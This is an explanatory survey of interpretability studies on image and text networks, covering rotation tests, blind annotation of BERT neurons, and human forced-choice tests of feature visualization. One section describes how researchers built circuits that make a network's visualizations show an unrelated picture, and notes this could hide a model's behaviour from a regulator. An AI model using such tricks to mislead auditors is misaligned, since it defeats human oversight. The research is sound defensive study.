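AlexNet applies a rule called ReLU to each unit, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue that ReLU distinguishes the units from other directions. It turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), so it discards information only along the units' axes. Rotating the activations before ReLU changes what it discards, and in general no later adjustment can recover the values the original network produced. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the only changes made before ReLU that can be undone after it are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, neither of which moves the axes.

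They then ran the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. As the axes turned, the fraction of interpretable units fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block of layers. The fraction stayed level in a ResNet-50 that they trained without that final ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it.

So Network Dissection doesn't automatically favour units, and the 2017 result does not hold for every network. The explanation is not conclusive, because the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer units that matched any concept, so rotation could remove fewer matches. Also, in the layers inside the blocks, the fraction that matched a concept tended to rise with rotation even in the ordinary ResNet-50.

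Zhou and colleagues also trained an AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations. They found significantly fewer detectors, although the network was slightly more accurate. They suspect that the rescaling lets the axes drift during training, with much the same effect as a random rotation.

### Principal components and learned directions

The rotation test compares units with random directions, so it does not show whether some carefully chosen directions are better than units. One long-established choice is the principal components. The first is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

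In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared units with principal components in AlexNet, using 22 participants. For each unit or component, they arranged images in order from one end of its range to the other, then made a second row with the same images shuffled. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with units. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in activations, while the same share took 2,782 units. In most layers, removing the top components reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the top units did.

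Dey and colleagues used a different task from Network Dissection, and participants could pass it fairly easily without understanding much. A participant can notice that neighbouring images look alike, perhaps because they get steadily darker, without being able to name what changes. The result is still compatible with the rotation test. Principal components are fitted to the network's activations, while rotated axes are drawn at random, so units can score higher than rotated axes and lower than principal components.

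*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which scored directions by the similarity of their top images, points to the same conclusion. Its cluster directions scored higher than single units, principal components and directions from a sparse autoencoder. The study also summed every pair of units in a layer. Most sums were less interpretable than the more interpretable unit in the pair, as the rotation test would suggest, but a good fraction were more interpretable than either.

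The similarity score only roughly approximates human judgment. The researchers compared it with human choices from an earlier experiment, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.71 at best, and only in early layers. The cluster directions also outscored the units in untrained networks, so at least part of their advantage must come from the photographs and the network's architecture.

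## Annotators reading BERT sentences: the same patterns in neurons and random directions

In the 2017 experiments on image networks, people rated phrases for units but not for random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues included random directions in their 2021 study of BERT, a text network. Their annotators read sets of sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them, and some sets were drawn at random, independently of the network.

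### Neuron 221

The study used the final layer of BERT, which produces 768 numbers for each word and for a marker that BERT places at the start of every sentence. The study used the marker's 768 numbers to represent the whole sentence. Each of the 768 positions is a neuron. For each neuron, the researchers listed the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four text collections, which cover questions, encyclopedia articles and books.

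For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of trivia questions were about songs and their lyrics. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In the books, they described someone taking an object out of a container.

Any one of these lists would persuade a reader. Someone who saw only the Wikipedia list would call 221 a neuron for dates, but that name wouldn't fit the sentences from the books. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the neuron seems to encode one simple concept but encodes something far more complex.

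Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. An average of about 1 would mean that a typical neuron kept the same meaning in all four, and about 4 would mean that its meaning changed with each one. Using only text like the model's training data would not have prevented the mistake either, because Google trained BERT on both Wikipedia and books.

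### The blind comparison

The annotators read 87 sets of ten sentences. Of these, 25 contained the top-activating sentences for a single neuron, 33 contained the top sentences along a random direction, and 29 contained sentences drawn at random. Two annotators read each set and said whether they saw a pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
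|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Random directions did as well as neurons, as in the 2013 image experiment, but this time the annotators were blinded and there was a null control, made up of 29 sets of ten unrelated sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in only 14% of these random sets, so sentences ranked by BERT clearly look more alike than unrelated ones. But at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29. Counting each annotator's answers separately, they reported a pattern 19 times out of 58, or 33%. A researcher who labels neurons without a second reader can expect false patterns at roughly that rate.

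*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the 2021 paper gives no confidence intervals. Wilson's formula, which suits percentages from small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of sets, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 of 25 neurons, the interval is about 61% to 91%. For random directions it is 66% to 91%, and for random sentences 6% to 31%.

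The gap between ranked and random sentences is therefore well supported, but the match between neurons and random directions is much less precise. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated with the same formula, runs from neurons being 18 percentage points ahead to 23 points behind. The 58 sets are too few to rule out a 15-point advantage for neurons, which would be worth knowing about.

The underlying counts also call for some caution, because one breakdown in the paper adds up to 204 annotations, while two readings of 87 sets would give 174. Some sets may have had extra readers, or the breakdown may include annotations from outside this comparison.

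### Three sentences out of ten

Annotators could report a pattern when as few as three of the ten sentences shared any property, and a rule this loose by itself leads them to report patterns.

Suppose 5% of all sentences mention an animal. The chance that at least three of ten random sentences do so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.0115,

or about 1.2%. That sounds safe, but the annotator isn't looking for animals in particular. Sentences can also share a colour word, a place name, a quotation, a spelling mistake or a mention of money. If there are 50 such properties, each with a 5% base rate and independent of the others, the chance that at least one of them reaches three sentences is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)⁵⁰, or about 44%.

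The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Sentences that must share the property | Chance for one property | Chance for at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 44% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.006% | 0.3% |

Requiring five sentences would have removed nearly all of these accidental patterns. Accidental patterns are also more likely when a property is common. A property found in one sentence in five, such as mentioning a family member in a novel, appears in at least three of ten sentences about 32% of the time by chance, even if it is the only property considered.

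The 44% is only an illustration, because real properties aren't independent and nobody knows how many an annotator considers. But it is fairly close to the 33% rate for individual annotators, which is what you would get from someone who checked about 34 independent properties with a 5% base rate.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous example. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. Annotators also try many ideas when they look for a pattern, but nobody records how many they tried and dropped, so the same correction isn't possible. Researchers can instead give annotators randomly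 drawn sentences and measure how often they find a pattern when there is nothing to find.

Many studies of the period lacked such a control. A few months before the BERT paper, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, also required a pattern to appear in at least three text fragments, but showed their experts 25 fragments per neuron instead of ten. The experts examined 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to appear in three fragments if the text were random. However, a property found in 5% of text fragments would appear in at least three of 25 random fragments about 13% of the time, so 50 such properties would yield about six accidental patterns per neuron.

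That doesn't make their patterns spurious. The experts connected 65% to 80% of the fragments to some pattern. At the minimum size of three fragments each, 3.6 patterns could cover at most 10.8 of the 25 fragments, or 43%, so many of the patterns must have been larger. Some were also very concrete, such as fragments that all end in the word "substitutes". But we can learn little from the fact that every neuron had a pattern, because a random set of 25 fragments might well have had one too.

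### Collections in separate regions

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for what their annotators saw. One is that each text collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences that English allows. The researchers found that the collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so there is no reason to expect a neuron's top ten sentences from Wikipedia to share a theme with its top ten from the books.

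One neuron can then acquire several names. Suppose its activation is about 5 for sentences on topic A, 4 for topic B, 3 for topic C and close to 0 for everything else. If a collection includes all three topics, the top ten sentences will be about A. Without A they will be about B, and with only C they will be about C. All three lists are accurate, but each leaves out two of the three topics the neuron responds to.

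This can't fully explain neuron 221, because Wikipedia has plenty of sentences about songs. The form of a sentence probably matters as well as its topic. BERT produces very different lists of numbers at the start marker for a trivia question and an encyclopedia sentence about the same song, and these lists don't follow meaning closely. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, measured how well the similarity of two sentences' lists matches people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the start marker scored 29 on average over seven tests. GloVe, an older method that gives every word a fixed list of numbers, scored 61 when they averaged the lists for the words in each sentence. So the regions that BERT's sentences fall into may reflect length, punctuation and style as much as subject.

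The same problem appears in image networks, even when no person has to find a theme. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) applied Network Dissection's overlap score to the same network twice, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly to something, 69 received labels with very different meanings. Few of these neurons seem to respond to both concepts, since only 7 of the 69 passed the 0.04 cut-off for both labels. For the other 62, at least one label matched in one collection but not in the other.

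Later papers have mostly taken this as the study's lesson. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite it as a case of dataset bias in top-activating examples. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests building test collections that contain every concept of interest. For a language model, that could mean its own training data, though the amount of computing required is a serious obstacle. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took a less demanding precaution, checking that the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of the many smaller collections that make up the Pile, a large text dataset.

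But pooling the collections can hide some of the topics a neuron responds to. For the invented neuron above, a pooled ranking shows ten sentences, all about topic A, so the researcher gives the neuron one name instead of three and misses topics B and C. It is safer to write the description from one collection and test it on the others, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* draws a similar lesson from the study. The description "begins with a date" for neuron 221 would have failed this test.

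### Neighbouring sentences

The second explanation is that similar sentences cluster in BERT's activation space, which can give even a random direction a coherent top ten. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated a locality score, meant to measure how close together a set of sentences is in the space. The score was 0.026, against 0.010 in the comparison, as expected if similar sentences cluster. This doesn't show that closeness caused the patterns, since sentences could be close together because of a shared theme or something annotators never noticed.

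There is better evidence that BERT's final layer groups similar things. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted about 210,000 words from news sentences into 1,000 clusters, using the numbers BERT produced for each word in its context. Three annotators looked at 279 of the final-layer clusters and judged 243 (87%) meaningful, with fairly good agreement even after a correction for chance. For example, decimal numbers that were percentages and those that were sums of money fell into separate, neighbouring clusters.

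The 87% has the usual weakness that the annotators saw no random groups of words for comparison. But Dalvi and colleagues also ran an automatic check. They counted a cluster as matching a grammatical category, such as "cardinal number", only if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category, and 30% of the 1,000 clusters passed. A random group of a couple of hundred words would almost never pass. The clusters contain words, not sentences, so this result supports the explanation only indirectly. Still, it is hard to argue after this check that the patterns in BERT's final layer exist only in the annotators' minds.

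The shape of the space also affects how much we can learn from the 33 random directions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in BERT and similar models a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. Suppose that in the earlier three-unit example, unit 1 ranged over hundreds while the other two ranged from 0 to 10. Nearly every random direction would then rank the photos by unit 1, either highest first or lowest first, so 33 directions would give little more than two rankings. A dimension that is large but nearly constant has no such effect, because it adds about the same amount to every sentence's score. If BERT's rogue dimensions vary a lot between sentences, the 33 directions partly duplicate one another, and the true uncertainty is wider than the Wilson interval suggests.

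### Generous and sparing annotators

The third explanation is that annotators differ in how readily they report patterns. The annotator who reported the fewest averaged 0.56 per direction, and the one who reported the most averaged 1.6, nearly three times as many. Unless the second annotator happened to get much clearer sets of sentences, a figure like "2.5 patterns per neuron" depends partly on who did the annotating.

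The random sets support the same conclusion. If two people each said yes to a third of the 29 sets at random, they would both say yes to about three. The actual number was four, so on random sentences, one annotator's answer did little to predict the other's. The annotators split on 11 sets, far more than the four in which both saw something. You would expect this if people try different properties, or stop looking at different points, and sometimes find one that three sentences share.

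### How much was imagination

A rough calculation can separate accidental patterns from the rest. Pool the neurons and random directions, which gives 58 top-activating sets, and both annotators saw a pattern in 47 of them, or 81%. Suppose that some share s of these sets had a theme so plain that both annotators always reported it, and that the remaining sets behaved just like random sentences, with both annotators seeing a pattern 14% of the time. Then

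s + (1 − s) × 0.14 = 0.81,

which gives s ≈ 0.78. Accidental patterns would account for (1 − 0.78) × 0.14, or about 3% of all the sets, which is about one in 27 of the sets in which both annotators saw something. If the true rate for random sentences were 31%, at the top of its interval, the share would rise to about one in ten.

By this estimate, apophenia explains only a small part of the result. The top sentences for a neuron or a random direction usually have something in common. The model is crude because real themes vary in clarity. It also counts two annotators who both say yes as agreeing, although one may have noticed a topic and the other a punctuation mark.

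The calculation also leaves out the more serious mistake of treating a label that fits the top ten sentences as a description of the whole neuron. Comparing against random sentence sets doesn't reveal this error, because the theme in the top ten is real. The 82% rate for random directions shows that such a theme is weak evidence about a neuron.

### Directions that hold in all four collections

Bolukbasi and colleagues allow that some directions may carry a concept throughout BERT's activation space, while others carry it only in one region. They looked for directions that keep their meaning in all four collections. Of the direction-property pairs they checked, 1.9% held in all four.

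The chance rate of 1.7% given in a footnote is close to 1.9%, but it applies to a match in a single collection. If chance matches in the four collections were independent, the probability of a match in all four would be 0.017⁴, or about one in 12 million. Even if they were far from independent, 1.9% would be well above chance.

The low percentage is also less discouraging than it looks. It is a share of pairings between directions and properties, and most directions have nothing to do with most properties, so most pairings should fail even in a network where every direction had a clear meaning. The percentage doesn't measure how interesting the surviving properties are. A direction that tracks sentence length or question marks would pass in every collection and reflect something real and stable about BERT, but few people would call it a concept.

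### Why neurons did no better than random directions

The tie between neurons and random directions may be due in good part to the layer that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose. In AlexNet, where units beat rotated axes in 2017, ReLU acts on each unit separately. BERT's final output comes from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results, and no function like ReLU acts on the positions of that total one by one. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* explains that, in theory, single positions in the residual stream should therefore be no more likely to carry information than random directions.

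In practice, these positions are somewhat special. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to Adam, the training algorithm most developers use, because it scales its adjustments separately for each position. The researchers ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes. But a by-product of training could easily be too weak to show up in a sample of 25 neurons. The BERT result is therefore little evidence about neurons that do pass through a rule like ReLU, such as the ones Geva and colleagues studied.

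A later experiment with a stricter criterion supports this reading. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used AI judges on Pythia, a family of small language models. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a direction and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a pattern that three fragments happen to share scores close to zero. One dictionary feature received the plausible description "actions performed by a subject or object" but scored −0.11, slightly worse than no description.

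Under this test, too, single positions in the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. Dictionary features scored higher than both, most clearly in the early layers. Their advantage shrank towards the end of the network and almost disappeared in the final layer, which corresponds to the layer in the BERT study. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the features there may be more complex, or may be better described by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them.

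## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its feature visualization?

In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in about four out of five sets of top-activating sentences, whether the sets came from neurons or from random directions. You therefore learn little about a unit by asking people whether they see a meaning in it. In a stricter test, people study images that a unit responds to and use the meaning they find to predict which of two new images will activate it more. Their predictions are checked against the unit's actual activations, so a theme that exists only in the observer's mind should do no better than chance.

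Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed tests of this kind in 2017 under the name forward simulation, and researchers first used them on networks' final answers. Feature visualizations also needed such a test, because researchers tune the optimization until the images look like something and hand-pick some of the examples they publish. An attractive appearance is therefore weak evidence that an image is informative.

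### The forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested Olah and colleagues' visualization method on GoogLeNet, the network Olah's team had used. In a typical trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that activated a unit strongly, and the other side showed nine that activated it weakly. Between these reference images were two photographs, the query images. The participant picked the one they thought would also activate the unit strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then showed the correct answer.

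Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best people could do, so they made the choice as clear as possible. They ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly each activated the unit. The weak query image came from the bottom 20 and the strong one from those ranked 91st to 110th, so each was within 0.25% of one end of the ranking.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew image networks judged 45 units from GoogLeNet, which consists largely of nine modules with four parallel branches each. The researchers drew one random unit from every branch of every module and added nine that they picked by hand because the visualizations looked easy to interpret. Each participant judged the units with synthetic reference images (the feature visualizations), with natural ones (top- and bottom-ranked photographs), and with none. The second experiment varied the number of reference images.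 It had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units, 20 of which were also in the first experiment.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants scored close to 50%. Feature visualizations clearly told people something about the units, then, but ordinary photographs told them more. To see how much more, suppose a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and tosses a coin in the rest. The expected score is

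k + (1 − k)/2,

so a score of 82% means k = 64%, and a score of 92% means k = 84%. In the second experiment the gap is wider, at 44% against 82%. Participants were also faster with photographs, by about 3.7 seconds per correct answer, and more often very confident.

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to beat laypeople but found no significant difference, though with 13 laypeople and 10 experts they could have missed a modest one. Hand-picking the units raised scores slightly, and the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the synthetic and natural conditions. By this measure, the attractive examples in publications are only slightly unrepresentative.

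The researchers also asked participants how well the synthetic images explained a unit's top photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. The average rating was neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. After the second experiment, ratings had risen significantly for only one of the three units rated. So people can predict a unit's response fairly well from pictures that they don't find intuitive. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and can't explain how the participants did it.

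Some participants said they had relied on the weakly activating images, because if one query image obviously belonged with those, the other had to be the answer. This is a weakness in the test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found that people can score above 50% by elimination even when the strongly activating reference images carry almost no information about the unit.

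One could also object that natural reference images have an unfair advantage, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, so that is the right thing to test. This is reasonable, but the similarity between reference and query images still makes the scores harder to interpret. If all of a unit's top photographs show dogs on lawns, the strong query image probably does too, and a participant can match them without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog, its fur or the grass. A high score with photographs therefore shows that people can recognise which images activate a unit strongly, though they may still be wrong about why.

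### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues recommended feature visualization as a way to separate the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. If the method works, someone who has seen a unit's visualizations should be able to predict how the unit responds when part of a photograph is hidden.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of uniform colour over a different spot. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Because both copies show the same scene, participants could not choose between them by matching subject matter,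 such as dogs to dogs.

The study covered 18 units from GoogLeNet. Its main results come from 250 Mechanical Turk workers who passed attention checks, divided into five groups of 50. One group saw feature visualizations as reference images, another saw top-activating photographs, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that affected the unit's activation most. The last group saw no reference images.

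People shown feature visualizations were right 67% of the time (the abstract gives 68%), compared with 66% to 67% for the groups shown three other kinds of reference image and 60% for the group shown none. The group without reference images differed significantly from the rest, but the differences among the other four groups were not significant.

If people would get 60% of trials right without help, feature visualizations corrected about (67 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 18%, of the trials they would otherwise have got wrong. This may overstate the benefit, because Zimmermann and colleagues also tested simple rules that ignore the unit, and some scored above 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer patch.

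Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The two first authors took the whole test and beat the crowd by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Participants spent several seconds on each trial, and longer when they had reference images to study. They often disagreed with one another. Average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, never exceeded 0.40. Agreement was relatively low among those who saw feature visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to photographs and so take the same cues from them. Different people may also read different things into the same strange picture.

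The test may underrate what people understood. In some trials the two squares changed the activation by similar amounts, which made the right answer nearly arbitrary, and people did better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size also can't neatly cover every feature that a unit responds to. The group with blurred photographs did no better than the others, although those images pointed straight at the patch that mattered, which should have been a strong hint. If that hint didn't raise the score, the test might also fail to detect a real advantage of feature visualization. The study is good evidence that any such advantage is small in these conditions, and weaker evidence that there is none.

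### A control group that scored 83%

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a visualization method called MACO. It treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and optimizes only the phases. This prevents the fine-grained noise that spoils older visualizations of large modern networks.

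Fel and colleagues tested MACO with the covered-photograph task, using units in the output layer. Each of these units stands for one ImageNet category, such as peacock, hot dog or broccoli. In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. Control participants, who saw no visualizations, were right in 83% of trials.

The square that did the least damage usually landed on the background, so participants could guess, without knowing anything about the unit, that hiding a patch of sky mattered less than hiding the peacock. The same rule produced a control score of only 60% in 2021, probably because those units came from the middle layers, where a unit may respond to a texture or a small part of an object that people can't guess from the photograph alone.

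The pilot shows why a test of this kind needs a control group. A group that scored 85% with MACO images would have been only two percentage points above the 83% baseline, but would have seemed to do very well compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A high baseline also makes real improvements harder to detect. If a visualization gave people the right answer in half of the trials they would otherwise miss, the score would rise only from 83% to 91.5%.

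Choosing the most extreme placements, to give participants a clear signal, made the trials easier for people without an explanation as well as for those with one. Fel and colleagues moved the less damaging square onto another object in the photograph, or onto a different part of the same object, so that both copies hid something that looked important.

In the main study, 174 people each did 57 trials, covering 19 categories in three networks. The researchers excluded 17 others for scoring significantly below chance, which probably raised the averages a little. They compared four groups by the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. People who saw MACO images had about 2.5 times the odds of the control group. People who saw a version that fades out parts of the picture that the optimization had hardly changed had about twice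 the odds of the control group. Someone who would get 60% right without help would get about 79% right with the first kind of image and 75% with the second.

The older method of Olah and colleagues was not significantly better than no visualizations, but its estimated effect was positive. The reported differences imply that it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, which would raise the same person's accuracy from 60% to 66%. This gain is nearly as large as the one Zimmermann and colleagues measured in 2021, so the older pictures probably help a little.

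MACO's success was with output units, which are the easiest to explain. Training attaches a category name to each one, so a participant who recognises broccoli in the visualization only has to find the broccoli in the photograph. The study shows that people can recognise the subjects of MACO pictures, but it did not test the harder question of whether the pictures would help them work out what an unnamed unit in a middle layer does. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network.

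### Networks built to produce false pictures

All these tests assume that a unit's visualization is related to how the unit responds to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2023) showed that this need not be true by building networks in which the two are unrelated.

Their first method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers want a new unit, A, that behaves like F on photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut under feature visualization. They train a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualization process. This is easy, because feature visualization starts from noise and never arrives at anything that could pass for a photograph. The circuit then works roughly like this:

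B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation, say 1,000. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 12 and D = 1. Since E is 1, B is ReLU(1 − 1,000) = 0 and C is ReLU(12) = 12, so A = 12, the same as F. During feature visualization E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The optimization can raise A only by raising D, so it produces an image of a doughnut.

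Geirhos and colleagues could also replace D with a new unit whose weights encode any picture they chose, and they used this to make the feature visualizations of GoogLeNet's output units show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E occasionally made a mistake.

Their second method needs no classifier and relies on optimized images activating units far more strongly than photographs do. Borowski and colleagues had also noticed this difference, which was about a factor of ten. Geirhos and colleagues added units to ResNet-50 that stay at zero for every training photograph and switch on only at these unnatural levels, where they determine the result of the optimization. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked almost the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

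Geirhos and colleagues present the deceptive network as a proof of concept and grant that the scenario may rarely be plausible. They say it could matter if a company wanted to hide something about its model from a regulator who inspects it with feature visualizations. An auditor who didn't train the network can't rule this out by looking at the pictures, so the objection that nobody builds ordinary networks to deceive has less force there.

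### The same check on an ordinary network

To find out whether the problem also exists without tampering, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a visualization of the "cat" output unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the layers as photographs of cats do. At each layer they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same category, for two photographs of different categories, and for a photograph and a visualization of the same category. They put the results on a common scale:

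(visualization similarity − different-category similarity) / (same-category similarity − different-category similarity).

A visualization scores 1 if the network processes it like another photograph of the category, and 0 if it resembles the category's photographs no more than an unrelated photograph does.

The score was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where a cat visualization and a pizza image produced activations about equally similar to those for a cat photograph. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

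That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. Photographs of cats also have sofas, lawns and indoor lighting in common. A good visualization should leave these out, so its score would be below 1 even if it showed exactly what the unit responds to. A score near 0 is harder to explain this way, particularly in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for textures and parts of objects. The researchers also looked only at visualizations of output units, and those of middle-layer units might score higher.

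The result doesn't contradict the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. A cartoon of a cat has few of the colours and textures of a photograph, but people can still tell from it which photographs to expect. People may be able to draw the right conclusion from an image that the network handles in an unusual way, but they then supply part of the connection from their own knowledge of cats.

### What a maximum leaves open

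Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization is guaranteed to be informative. Suppose an observer knows which images activate a unit most and least, and both activation values. If the observer predicts the midpoint of those values for a new image, the error can't exceed half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge about the unit, no way of reading the visualization guarantees a smaller error, even if the observer knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

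Two units can have the same feature visualization but respond very differently to other inputs. For example, a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 could have the activation x¹⁰ or 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Both functions increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so a perfect feature visualization would be the same for both. At x = 0.5, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999.

Even if a unit is linear, which is a very strong assumption, its feature visualization doesn't guarantee that an observer can predict its activation once it has two inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the rules 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but for the input (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. The guarantee holds for a linear unit with one input. For units whose activation changes slowly enough from one image to another, there is a weaker guarantee that the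 observer can tell whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

The proof is about the worst case, so people could still usually be right about the units of a network trained on photographs, and the forced-choice results suggest that they often are. But Borowski and colleagues took both query images from the extreme ends of the ranking, where knowing the extremes helps most. Almost all photographs lie in between, and the experiment didn't test how well people would predict a unit's response to those. They proposed a version with more similar query images as future work.

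*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other methods such as top-activating photographs. Geirhos and colleagues add that photographs aren't a complete safeguard, since other researchers have manipulated those too.

### Newer visualization methods

Newer methods try to make the pictures more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs or patches that matter to a unit and records the distribution of activations they produce in earlier layers. It then adjusts an image to produce a similar distribution, instead of maximizing the unit's activation, and gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit. This addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found, and in a user study the pictures were easier to understand than those from earlier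 methods. However, the image now depends heavily on the chosen photographs, so it may partly repeat what a person would have learned from looking at them.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which learns from photographs to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, nudges each step towards higher activation of the unit. In a blinded pilot, they compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate the unit.

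The pilot used 100 dictionary features from DINOv3, a large image network. For each feature and method, raters saw a grid of four images without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear). Four raters were people and two were AI judges.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
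| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, which is decent evidence that its pictures look clearer. They agreed on little else. Person 3 must have given the lowest possible score to at least 98 of the 100 MACO grids, while Person 1 gave the same grids an average of 2.77, barely below EnergyDPS. It is also unclear which of the other two methods scored higher, because the paper's summary gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the individual scores average 2.02 and 1.79.

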